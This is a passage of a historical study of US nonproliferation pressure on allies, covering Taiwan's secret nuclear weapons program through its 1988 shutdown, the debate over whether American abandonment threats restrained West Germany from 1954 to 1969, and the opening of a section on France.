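A few months after President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, the State Department asked the CIA for a formal estimate of Taiwan's nuclear prospects. In the November 1972 estimate, which Burr (2007) published in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, the analysts judged that Taiwan then intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They thought the Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but that Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978.

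They also doubted that Taiwan would go on to test or stockpile nuclear devices, because a test might provoke the attack it was supposed to deter and would alienate Japan and the United States. On this reading, Taiwan was hedging. In April 1973 the State Department's intelligence bureau found no plans for a systematic weapons program. CIA analysts concluded in 1974 that Taiwan ran its nuclear program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years. Hedging would fit all three assessments, so they differ less than they seem to.

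Taiwan's hedging alone worried the United States, mainly because of China. Even before India's test, the Nixon administration watched Taiwan closely. Evidence of a Taiwanese bomb could spoil the new relationship with Beijing, or start a war that the United States had promised to join. Burr writes that the wish for rapprochement with Beijing motivated the American effort. That wish probably explains the effort's intensity, but the administration had already refused to sell Taiwan a reprocessing plant in 1969, well before Nixon's trip to China.

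The same rapprochement gave Taiwan's leaders a stronger reason to want the bomb. CIA analysts noted that people in Taipei were asking how long they could count on full American support. Nixon had committed to reducing the American military presence on the island, and in the summer of 1974 the United States withdrew the nuclear weapons it kept there. American policy toward China was therefore encouraging a weapons program that could undermine that policy, and officials tried to manage the problem by controlling Taiwan's laboratories.

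### The promises of 1973

In November 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that Taiwan was negotiating with a German firm for a reprocessing plant. American officials objected to the deal with both governments. At first they gave the Taiwanese only practical reasons, saying that the plant was uneconomic and would be hard for the IAEA to inspect. The inspection problem was serious because Beijing had taken over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the IAEA was under pressure to end its dealings with Taiwan. A plant that needed constant inspection might force the agency to leave, which would leave all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities uninspected.

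Cheng called the plant small, but other information suggested that it could process fifty tons of fuel a year. The West German Foreign Office pressured the seller, Uhde, which withdrew in early February 1973. The next day Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan told the American ambassador that Taiwan had decided not to buy a reprocessing plant. South Korea also gave up its purchase three years later, after its seller had withdrawn.

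In October American officials learned that Taiwan had been talking to Belgian and French companies about another plant. They sent a study team of diplomats and nuclear specialists, who toured the installations in November. The team told Shen it had found hints that parts of his government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and it warned that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea and would limit itself to peaceful work.

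William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat and a member of the team, would not guarantee that this promise would last. He thought some Taiwanese might still "nudge" the government toward weapons work, and he advised going straight to Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and the president's son, if anything suspicious turned up.

### The pledge of September 1976

By the summer of 1976 Chiang Kai-shek was dead, his son held real power, and American embassies were again reporting that Taiwan wanted to buy reprocessing equipment in Europe. Rudolf Rometsch, the IAEA's head of safeguards, inspected INER and left worried about secret reprocessing work. He spoke to a reporter, and at the end of August *The Washington Post* ran a story headlined "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel." Shen complained of "wild reports," but was careful about how much he denied.

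The State Department now believed it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret INER program to acquire reprocessing technology. In September Ambassador Leonard Unger delivered a demand that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. Within days Taiwan's government replied in writing that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing." Chiang Ching-kuo at first tried to blur the issue with Unger, then gave his personal assurance, and his cabinet followed with a public declaration. Senators who had heard secret testimony from CIA director George H. W. Bush seemed satisfied, and Senator Clifford Case remarked that the United States had "ridden the ROC quite hard on this one."

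The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance, because it meant to keep watching. When Unger told Chiang in October that the watching would continue, the premier offered to let American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and work anywhere in its nuclear program. Unger worried that resident Americans would seem to show a lack of confidence in the IAEA, so he suggested periodic visits by expert teams instead.

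In November a Taiwanese ambassador assured Unger that his government "would be stupid" to seek reprocessing facilities after its September pledge. In early January 1977 the State Department learned that, despite that pledge, INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. A senior Taiwanese diplomat seemed bewildered and said he would look into it. He may have been sincere, because American officials repeatedly worried that INER's scientists and officers were acting without their foreign ministry's knowledge.

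### The exit port

The first of the new expert teams arrived that month. After its members explained how restrictive American policy on nuclear research had become, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes." Unger thought the team's findings confirmed that Taiwan's government had apparently decided to become able to make a nuclear explosive, and that INER was carrying this out.

Then an official, most likely an IAEA inspector, told a member of the American team in Tokyo about a discovery at the Canadian reactor. The pond where its used fuel cooled had an exit port that the IAEA's safeguards did not cover, so operators could have removed fuel through it without the inspectors knowing. Inspectors found no fuel missing. They blamed poor cooperation by the Taiwanese rather than any flaw in the safeguards, and there were other signs of deception at the reactor. The Institute for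 Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits the IAEA with a vital part in uncovering Taiwan's secret work in the 1970s, because it set out to inspect every nuclear facility there when the government volunteered little.

On March 26, 1977, the State Department, now under President Carter, sent Unger a script for the premier. Earlier demands had concerned particular purchases. This one covered the whole research program, on the ground that much of INER's work was far more relevant to a nuclear explosive than to electric power. Taiwan was to:

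- suspend operation of the Canadian reactor;
- hand over all its plutonium, some of which the United States had originally supplied for experiments;
- end all work leading to weapons-usable material, including enrichment and heavy-water production;
- place every present and future nuclear facility under its bilateral agreement with the United States;
- avoid anything that the United States, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

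The State Department even drafted Taiwan's reply (Burr 2007, *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*). Chiang agreed to the main demands in April. INER closed the hot lab, ended its dealings with the Dutch firm and shut down the reactor, telling most of its staff that the shutdown was routine maintenance. That spring, an American technical team found officials eager to comply. The embassy still warned against complacency, because Taiwan's fear for its security would keep giving some people an argument for the bomb.

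The terms for restarting the reactor show how detailed American supervision had become. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) required Taiwan to ship all the used fuel to a site the United States chose and to pay for the transport. Until then, IAEA staff would measure the fuel in the pond, watch each transfer to dry storage and seal each storage location. Taiwan could keep no more than about fifty used fuel elements in the pond at a time, a quarter of the reactor's core. INER could not chemically analyze fuel samples until the two governments had agreed on where analysis ended and reprocessing began. The United States would have continuing "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility in Taiwan.

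INER was also to convert the reactor, if practicable, to fuel with about 20 percent uranium-235. Such fuel contains less uranium-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium. Until then it could run the reactor on natural uranium for up to two years.

### The laser dispute of 1978

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in 1978, made it easier for American officials to threaten to cut off nuclear exports. Under the act, the United States could suspend these exports to a country that broke IAEA safeguards or its cooperation agreement with Washington. Taiwan was building a series of power reactors with American help, and the United States was the main supplier of their enriched uranium fuel. Officials could now present the loss of that help and fuel as a consequence of the law, much as Ambassador Sneider had pointed to Congress in Seoul.

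That summer another American team visited the Chungshan institute. Its director, General Tang, had not wanted them there and did not support his government's policy against nuclear weapons. The team found research related to laser isotope separation, which uses finely tuned laser light to separate uranium-235, and could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, who had become president that year. His letter, sent in the State Department cable *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), warned that the laser work had raised serious doubts about whether the US government could support a pending export license for two more power reactors. If research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water raised such doubts again, Vance would have to consider ending all nuclear exports to Taiwan. The accompanying talking points included a request for assurances that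 no such work would take place at INER, the Chungshan institute, or anywhere else in Taiwan or abroad. They also included a complaint that, after fifteen months, INER had still not converted its plutonium metal laboratory to other uses.

Chiang was angrier than Unger had ever seen him. He said the United States "should take the President's word." He complained that Taiwan's vulnerability and its "unique relationship" with the Americans let the United States treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate." He refused to discuss the letter and wanted such matters to go through his foreign ministry from then on. Within a week, though, he replied that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and that it had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons. He also renewed his offer to host American scientists.

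Chiang had some reason to feel unfairly treated over this charge. Vance conceded in his letter that nobody had deliberately evaded the 1977 agreement, and the talking points described some of the laser research as a gray area. The Americans had written the rules and decided afterward what they meant. But in 1976 Chiang's assurances had been a poor guide to what INER was doing, and his own general at the Chungshan institute did not support the policy. American officials called the reply "highly reassuring," and a State Department intelligence briefing at about that time found no evidence of a weapons development program. According to the National Security Archive, the US embassy concluded the same year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open.

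### The end of the treaty

In December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognize the government in Beijing. A nominally private office replaced the embassy in Taipei, and the defense treaty expired a year later.

Unger had advised in 1977 that Taiwan's nuclear behavior would depend partly on how safe it felt. At a defense symposium around the start of 1979, a senior Taiwanese official argued for developing nuclear weapons and said that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Others at the meeting strongly disagreed. The American government was tightening nuclear controls on Taiwan while withdrawing its protection. In the month of Carter's announcement, its lawyers were drafting a confidential assurance for a revised nuclear agreement, under which Taiwan would consider itself bound by the NPT and by the secret understandings of 1976 to 1978.

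For a while this seemed to work. An inspection team in May 1979 found INER's staff "highly cooperative." When West German firms sought a part in Taiwan's reactor projects in 1980, American officials proposed that the same assurances cover anything the Germans supplied, so that Taiwan would still be bound by its promises if it changed suppliers.

American officials were less successful with the research reactor. They had wanted it converted within about two years, but the conversion was repeatedly delayed. The State Department's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program* records that in October 1980 INER's experts disparaged the American plan and offered a partial conversion of their own. Taiwan first agreed to a work plan in writing in June 1982. An American technical team returned that September but did not bring up the return of used fuel.

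Meanwhile the reactor kept running. Negroponte (1986) reported in *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel* that it was discharging 180 used fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. He considered the safeguards adequate. A list of declassified papers from ISCAP (2014), the federal panel that hears declassification appeals, shows that American officials were still working on the conversion in December 1987, ten years after they had set the terms.

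### The informant

Taiwan's military had not given up on nuclear weapons. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2018), by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, reports that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered INER to become able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision. The military believed that Taiwan could not hold out longer than that against a Chinese attack. The timeframe suggests that Hau was by then planning for a war in which American help might not arrive in time.

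Such a program could advance far without a safeguards inspector noticing. Taiwan had decided early on not to rely on a full-scale test, which would have been impossible to hide on a small island. Its scientists instead used computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. They were designing a bomb small enough to fit inside a modified fuel tank on a fighter aircraft. They still lacked separated plutonium, so Taiwan was secretly building a fairly large reprocessing plant. The 1977 agreement forbade all this, but Albright and Stricker found that its wording left Taiwan room for interpretation. The Americans had a right to unlimited access, but it was of little use while they did not know where to look.

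Colonel Chang Hsien-yi could tell them. He had joined the Chungshan institute in 1967 and trained in the United States. He told Cheung that he and the other students understood they were there to learn weapons skills, whatever their papers said. In 1969 or 1970, a stranger who said he was with a company interested in nuclear power offered him lunch. Chang declined, and learned years later that the man was from the CIA. After returning to Taiwan in 1977, he led INER's work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions and rose to become its deputy director.

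The CIA approached Chang again during his trip to the United States in 1980, and this time he agreed to talk. He became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer he knew as "Mark" in safehouses around Taipei, where he confirmed other intelligence and described INER's recent projects. He also photographed documents. Albright and Stricker conclude that Chang was not spying in the 1970s, although many accounts have assumed he was, so somebody else must have been supplying information then.

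### The shutdown of 1988

In January 1988 the CIA took Chang, his wife and their three children out of Taiwan. American officials expected Taiwanese intelligence to identify him because his information had become so specific, and a trial would have embarrassed both governments, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. Taiwan was beginning to move from martial law toward elections, and Albright and Stricker write that the Reagan administration had decided to act in 1987 because it feared that General Hau might seize control after Chiang's death and order the bomb built.

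American officials went to the INER compound soon after Chang left and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling radioactive material, that violated the earlier understandings. The United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and close the Canadian reactor for good. It also required the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to sign another pledge to give up weapons research. The Taiwanese filled the secret reprocessing plant with concrete, which took fifty trucks and most of the island's output for the day. American specialists supervised the removal of the reactor's heavy water and irradiated fuel. By late 1988 the United States no longer had serious concerns about the program, though moving most of the fuel took a few years.

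Some experts believe that Taiwan was close to a bomb by then, though that depends on what "close" means. Its design work may have been well advanced, but Burr reports that it had not separated any plutonium, and the plant for doing so was unfinished. Taiwan was still some way from Hau's goal of being able to build a bomb within three to six months.

Inspections, informants and American control of reactor fuel each made up for a weakness in the others. Inspectors found physical evidence at known sites, such as the exit port, but they could not detect a conversation with a Dutch company or a weapons code on a computer. People inside the program could reveal those things, but until 1988 the Taiwanese government could dismiss most suspicions with a civilian explanation. Albright told Cheung that the cover stories were "unbelievably good," and that Chang supplied evidence Taiwan could not deny.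 Knowing about the program would have achieved little without a way to put pressure on Taiwan. By the mid-1980s Taiwan had six power reactors with a combined capacity of 4,900 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and they ran mostly on American fuel. This dependence was also why Taiwan had let the inspectors in, since few governments would otherwise have given a foreign power free access to their laboratories.

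Every promise before 1988 failed in some way. Taiwan was looking for reprocessing technology again within three years of the 1973 assurances and within four months of the 1976 pledge. The 1977 agreement held better while American teams kept coming back, but the military found ways around it once supervision had become slow talks about reactor fuel. The 1988 agreement has lasted. Monitoring continued, and Taiwan would have needed years to rebuild the reactor and plutonium plant it had lost.

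### Restraint without a guarantee

The United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear weapons program even while formally abandoning Taiwan. That success is unexpected if allies seek nuclear weapons because they fear abandonment. Albright and Stricker stress that Taiwan had neither settled its conflict with China nor fully trusted the United States to save it. In their account, Taiwan had no better choice, because if it had defied the United States it would have lost its reactor fuel, its imports for defense and industry, and its closest friend, and would still have faced China.

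China's hostility also helped the United States. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978, warned that China would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, so a bomb might provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent. The United States and China shared some information about Taiwan's nuclear activities at meetings called "Opera Organizations."

Burr adds that secrecy probably helped, because Chiang could give way without worrying about public opinion. But Lanoszka points out that if the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, it is unclear how much other governments could have learned from the episode about the consequences of seeking a bomb.

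Guarantees may still matter. Taiwan remained interested in the bomb after every American success of the 1970s, and Hau gave his order in 1985, after the treaty had ended. The Americans could stop Taiwan without a firmer guarantee, but they had to do so repeatedly, and with one they might have needed fewer inspections and no spy.

### Whether Chang was right

Taiwan issued a warrant for Chang's arrest, which expired in 2000. He has never gone back. In 2025, he told Cheung from his home in Idaho that there had been "no betrayal" and that he had acted for the good of Taiwan's people. He said he had taken Deng's threat seriously and regarded people on both sides of the strait as Chinese, and that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had made him more convinced that the program must stop. In 2017, Focus Taiwan reported him as saying that he had also feared ambitious politicians would use the weapons, a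 fear similar to the Reagan administration's worry about Hau.

Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies at Tamkang University in Taiwan, calls Chang a traitor and thinks the weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. Other critics say one officer had no right to decide for the whole island. Some compare Taiwan to Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil and was later invaded by Russia.

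Su Tzu-yun, a director at a Taiwanese defense institute, thinks Taiwan has lost little by not building a bomb, because precision missiles can now destroy a landing force, which is what its planners wanted small nuclear weapons for. Some observers also argue that Taiwan's chip industry deters an invasion better than a bomb would. Albright believes a bomb would have made a Chinese attack more likely and could have led the United States to cut its military aid. Wu also warned of an attack, writing in 1988 that nuclear weapons would give China a reason to strike first and that a small island would have no room to absorb the blow.

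The objection that Chang decided alone is serious, but nobody in Taiwan could have put the matter to a vote in the 1980s. The country was under martial law until 1987, and the program was kept secret from its citizens. The military consequences are harder to judge. The Diplomat acknowledges that a Taiwanese bomb might have lowered the overall chance of war and secured the island's independence, while badly damaging the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That assumes Taiwan could have finished the bomb before China or the United States stepped in, and judging by the previous twenty years, one of them would probably have found out. Ending the program did leave Taiwan dependent for its safety on the United States, which had ended their defense treaty.

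## West Germany and the threat of abandonment, 1954 to 1969

Taiwan gave up its weapons program after the United States ended their alliance, but in West Germany the Americans stayed, with six divisions and a large stock of nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about whether American threats to leave kept West Germany from getting its own bomb. If such threats work anywhere, they should have worked there, because the country bordered the Soviet bloc and could not have held off the Soviet army alone.

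### The pledge of 1954

In the early 1950s the United States wanted to rearm West Germany without having to defend Europe indefinitely. President Dwight Eisenhower hoped that a European Defense Community, a treaty merging the forces of France, West Germany and their smaller neighbors, would let American troops go home. After France stalled, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned the NATO allies in December 1953 that if the treaty failed, the United States would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy, which they understood to mean withdrawal.

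*The Shadow of Exit from NATO* (Schuessler and Shifrinson 2019) argues that Dulles was not bluffing. Even so, the French parliament rejected the treaty in August 1954, and the Americans stayed. The British took the warning more seriously and promised to keep troops on the continent, which allowed West Germany to join NATO instead.

In return, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised "not to manufacture in its territory atomic, biological and chemical weapons," as quoted in Kühn's *Germany and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*. The promise did not cover weapons made in another country. Adenauer later told President John F. Kennedy that the promise was binding only as long as circumstances remained unchanged, and that Dulles had accepted this reading. A 1962 State Department study could not confirm that Dulles had accepted it.

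### The agreement with France and Italy

On July 13, 1956, *The New York Times* reported that Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to cut the US Army by a third. The report was unsubstantiated, and Eisenhower opposed withdrawing divisions from Europe. But Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States." That autumn he predicted in another letter that American troops would be gone from Germany, and perhaps from all of Europe, within four years. In October he moved Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, to the defense ministry.

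By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. Adenauer had already publicly discussed making them with France on French territory, which would have technically complied with the 1954 pledge.

Lanoszka considers the reported troop cuts the main cause. He points out that West German relations with Moscow had been improving since 1955, so a growing Soviet threat does not explain the timing. But there were other motives. A 1955 NATO exercise had simulated a nuclear war with more than five million West German casualties. *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024) also describes a desire for equality with Britain and France, and new doubts about American protection after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

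How far the three governments meant to go is still unclear. According to Kühn, the project might have led to three national weapons programs or to one European force. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it on his own initiative in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France. The Eisenhower administration responded to West German worries in these years by sending more tactical nuclear weapons to Europe, supplying the West German army with systems to deliver them and training West German pilots to drop them, but it kept the warheads in American custody.

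### The Multilateral Force

In 1960 the Eisenhower administration also proposed the Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would be under NATO command and have crews from several countries. It was meant to give allies such as West Germany a part in nuclear decisions, so that they would have less reason to want their own nuclear weapons.

Kennedy inherited the proposal, along with doubts about West German intentions. In 1961 he asked Adenauer directly whether the 1954 pledge still held. Adenauer said his government was not considering any nuclear experiments, but added his qualification about unchanged circumstances. Strauss was more candid. He told the physicist Otto Haxel that he was not so stupid as to think Germany could afford to build its own nuclear weapons, but that he wanted the ability to build them as a bargaining chip.

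West Germany became the only firm supporter of the Multilateral Force. Britain wanted to keep its own deterrent, and de Gaulle saw the fleet as a way to tie Europe to the United States. The Soviet Union came to reject any nonproliferation treaty that would permit the force. Even Kennedy suspected that the Germans would lose interest "once they realized how little they were getting for their money."

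President Lyndon Johnson's administration quietly gave up on the fleet around the beginning of 1965. The allies later got a Nuclear Planning Group, in which they could discuss nuclear strategy but not decide anything. Dropping the fleet removed an obstacle to the US-Soviet bargain that produced the NPT. It also meant that West Germany's leaders lost hope of sharing in a nuclear force just as the Americans were asking them to renounce nuclear weapons for good.

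### The case for threats

Gerzhoy concludes from this history that protection alone was not enough. Miller (2016) explains the reasoning in *Article Review 50*. An ally with a dangerous enemy can never be sure what its protector will do later, so it will be interested in nuclear weapons however strong the current guarantee. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued them, including several that had American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil. To stop such an ally, the protector must threaten to abandon it and also promise to stay if it complies. Whether the threat succeeds depends on how much the ally relies on the protector's forces.

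The clearest threat to West Germany came in 1963. On January 14 de Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community, and a week later he and Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship. Kennedy feared that they were forming a bloc that would push the United States out of Europe. In February he wrote to Adenauer of "mounting suspicion in the American Congress and public" that Europeans no longer wanted the Americans there. He warned that resentful people might press for a return to isolationism, and promised to do everything he could to prevent it. He thus presented abandonment as something other Americans might force on him, as Ambassador Sneider later did with the loan to South Korea.

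Within months the West Germans added a preamble to their treaty with France that affirmed their loyalty to NATO. Schuessler and Shifrinson regard this as a successful use of the threat to leave.

Gerzhoy's main evidence on the NPT is a February 1968 conversation between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat whom Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger had sent to Washington. According to the American record, Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and "face a very difficult period during which you might well be destroyed." Gerzhoy argues that West German leaders could not withstand the pressure to sign.

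Miller finds Gerzhoy's argument convincing overall. He thinks it explains why so many protected states wanted the bomb, which theories based only on reassurance do not. But he raises two problems. First, Gerzhoy does not make clear what counts as adequate reassurance. Troops and consultation are supposed to be enough, yet West Germany had both and, on Gerzhoy's own account, considered nuclear weapons again after Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force.

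Miller also asks why an ally would start a program if it could foresee that its protector would threaten to leave. He tentatively answers that the United States did not have a reputation for punishing proliferation until the 1970s, so the West Germans may not have expected the threat.

### Lanoszka's reply

Lanoszka, who thinks that threats to leave feed an ally's fears and that economic pressure does more, also disputes the West German episodes themselves.

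The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that American pressure in 1963 helped replace Adenauer with Ludwig Erhard, who was friendlier to Washington. Lanoszka replies that Adenauer, who was in his eighties, had already agreed after the 1961 election to step down to secure a coalition with the Free Democrats.

He has three objections to the evidence from 1968. West German leaders had already decided against the independent arsenal that Rostow was warning them not to build. Johnson's administration had chosen a policy of "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion." Barzel apparently left the warning out of his written summary of the conversation for Kiesinger. The last objection is especially strong, because the threat can hardly have changed the chancellor's mind if his envoy did not pass it on. Barzel may, however, have told him in person.

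Economic pressure did not work well either, as Lanoszka himself shows. By 1962 American troops in West Germany were costing the United States $749 million a year in foreign exchange. American officials wanted West Germany to offset this by buying American weapons, and they hinted that the troops might otherwise leave. In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly promised to keep the six divisions there as long as they were needed. The day before, he had privately told the West German defense minister that this depended on the payments.

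Erhard's government repeatedly fell behind on the payments it promised. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, it paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion promised, then cut taxes and expanded welfare programs. The Americans could not press very hard because a withdrawal would have weakened their own position in Europe.

This dispute was about money, so it is only indirect evidence of what economic pressure could have done about nuclear weapons. But it suggests that Lanoszka's preferred tool works only on an ally that is dependent. South Korea needed an American loan to build its second power reactor, but West Germany was accumulating dollars and gold while the United States was losing them.

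### The order of events

If threats to abandon West Germany changed its nuclear policy, the changes should have come after the threats. Kennedy's letter of February 1963 fits this best, since the preamble followed within months, but the preamble concerned West Germany's ties to France. The joint weapons project had ended almost five years earlier, and West Germany kept seeking a share in the Multilateral Force. Later in 1963 it also signed the treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, reluctantly and for the sake of the alliance. It gave up little in nuclear terms by signing, because it had no weapons to test. Its leaders were more worried that East Germany would gain diplomatic recognition by signing too.

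Rostow's warning fits less well. Gerzhoy notes that Kiesinger first attacked the NPT but became less hostile to it during 1967, and privately assured the Americans that West Germany would not stand in its way. Gerzhoy attributes the change to heavy American pressure, which is possible, but the change came before Rostow spoke to Barzel. West Germany did not sign the treaty until 21 months after the warning.

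Domestic politics accounted for much of the delay. Strauss, by then finance minister, feared that the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in," according to *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne 2026). He called the treaty "a new Versailles of cosmic dimensions" and threatened to bring down the government if it signed. Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister in the same government, supported it.

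American pressure eased in 1969, when President Nixon ordered officials not to use "arm twisting" over the treaty. Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*, passed this on as a rule for the government's public posture, which left room for private pressure. In *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969), the National Security Council asked for a study of ways to influence key countries. But in April Hughes (1969), the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported in *FRG* that the approaching election was beginning to matter more to the West German government than foreign pressure. He thought West Germany was extremely unlikely to sign before the vote.

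Brandt became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on November 28. According to an American document from the time, quoted by Lanoszka, the "absence of pressure" had helped reduce emotional resistance in Germany.

Brandt had his own reason to sign the treaty, because the Soviet bloc would not trust Ostpolitik, his policy of improving relations with Eastern Europe, while West Germany kept its nuclear options open. The treaty had also become easier to accept because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit it to 25 years and to let inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, apply the IAEA's safeguards in West Germany.

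The Americans offered reassurance as well. Rogers explained in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* that the Germans feared the NPT might outlast NATO and leave them with neither American protection nor the right to build a deterrent. He proposed a statement reaffirming the alliance. When West Germany signed the treaty, Rogers renewed the American guarantees and declared that the UN Charter gave no country the right to intervene unilaterally by force in West Germany, according to a State Department telegram (1969).

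Still, the alliance could influence West Germany without a timely threat. Kiesinger conceded in 1969 that there was "nothing you can do against a superpower" and that West Germany would have to sign. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr had written in mid-1968 that refusing would mean "going it alone not just without, but against the allies." He thought straining relations with the United States was the more serious danger. Both men knew how much West Germany depended on American protection without Rostow telling them. Lanoszka accepts this and calls the pressure diffuse. Gerzhoy could fairly reply that the pressure worked because everyone knew the Americans might leave.

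Lanoszka's own prediction, that threats deepen an ally's interest in the bomb, is also hard to confirm here. The joint project of 1957 came after a 1956 rumor that American troops would leave regardless of what West Germany did. Adenauer could avoid the danger in Kennedy's 1963 warning by complying, and no new weapons project followed it. No project followed in 1967 either, when the United States arranged to withdraw 35,000 military personnel, but Lanoszka's theory concerns large withdrawals that the leader decides on alone, and West Germany had negotiated this one. Korda (2018), in *The only choice is both choices*, compares West Germany with South Korea and concludes that a leader should not rely on assurance or coercion alone. The events of 1956 and 1963 are consistent with that conclusion.

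### Whether there was a program to stop

After 1958 West Germany may not have had a weapons program for the Americans to stop. In March 1969 French officials told the British that the West Germans were secretly working on plutonium and wanted a nuclear force. The British reviewed the evidence for months and, according to Bollfrass's *Strategic Gossip*, found no sign of a military program and thought one would be technically difficult. American intelligence had estimated in 1966 that West Germany could have a device ready to test in about a year if it ignored safeguards and other political restrictions. The two assessments differ on how hard the work would be, but neither is evidence that West Germany was doing it.

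Bollfrass thinks many political scientists have exaggerated West Germany's nuclear ambitions by combining intentions it plausibly had in the 1950s with the civilian technology it had in the 1960s. On this view, West Germany hardly had the nuclear ambitions whose end Gerzhoy is explaining.

West Germany faced other obstacles too. In 1957, leading West German nuclear physicists, whose help a weapons program would have needed, publicly rejected nuclear weapons for their country in the Göttingen Manifesto (Engelsberg Ideas, *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*). A weapons program might also have provoked a Soviet attack. In *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Lahti (2009) argues that this danger left West Germany no realistic way to build a bomb alone, while NATO made American protection believable enough to keep the country fairly satisfied. She adds that the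 United States had few ways to punish West Germany because it also needed to keep the country from turning neutral.

The West German case shows that a conditional threat can change an ally's diplomacy without driving it toward the bomb, at least when the ally depends heavily on the protector's army and has an easy way to comply. It also supports Gerzhoy's view that a threat must come with a promise. But the case cannot show that threatening to abandon an ally ends a weapons program, and West Germany's decision to sign the NPT followed an election, treaty concessions and renewed guarantees more closely than it followed any threat.

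### What West Germany kept

West Germany gave up less than South Korea or Taiwan did. When it signed the NPT, it stated that the treaty did not rule out a future European nuclear force. The United States accepted that a federated Europe could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France were a member.

West Germany also kept both routes to bomb material. In 1970 it founded Urenco with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium in centrifuges for power reactors, and in 1971 a reprocessing plant opened at Karlsruhe. West Germany did not ratify the NPT until 1975, and in the mid-1970s it sold sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil over American objections. In the same years the United States was making South Korea give up a much smaller reprocessing plant, and it soon got Taiwan to promise not to enrich uranium.

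The NPT allowed this. As the treaty neared approval, a State Department analyst had called such a position "nuclear pregnancy", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The analyst thought the United States would have to maintain its presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressure to leave the treaty and build weapons.

West Germany never took that course. The Karlsruhe plant closed in 1990, after protests and rising costs had turned the country against reprocessing, and Germany later gave up nuclear power. Kühn finds that the loss of a possible weapons option played no part in that decision.

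## Allies that built the bomb anyway: France, Israel and Pakistan

De Gaulle cancelled the joint weapons project with West Germany and Italy in 1958 but kept France's own program going, and France exploded a bomb in the Algerian desert on February 13, 1960. Israel had a crude weapon by about 1967, and Pakistan could probably have assembled one by the second half of the 1980s. All three countries were friendly to the United States, and American officials tried, with varying determination, to stop or slow their programs.

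### France and Britain

The United States began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the government from giving other countries information about nuclear weapons. The act hurt Britain most, because British scientists had worked on the American wartime project and expected the partnership to continue.

France had less to lose if the United States withheld help. The French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt had learned plutonium chemistry in Chicago in 1942 and continued the work in Canada. Prospectors found uranium in central France in 1948. At Marcoule, in the south, the French atomic energy commission built reactors that ran on natural uranium and a plant to reprocess their fuel. The United States could withhold bomb designs and enriched uranium, but French physicists could work out a design themselves, and a plutonium bomb required no enriched uranium.

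French leaders also had fresh reasons to doubt American protection. In 1954 the United States declined to bomb the forces besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and by the end of that year the French government had begun secret work on nuclear weapons. In 1956 President Eisenhower made Britain and France abandon their invasion of Egypt, mostly by refusing to help Britain defend the pound. In April 1958, before de Gaulle returned to power, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a nuclear test. De Gaulle later asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

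An American threat to abandon France would have been hard to believe. American troops could not defend West Germany without also protecting France, which lay behind it, so France would have kept much of its protection whatever it did. American troops in West Germany still protected France after de Gaulle withdrew it from NATO's military command in 1966 and expelled the American forces based in France.

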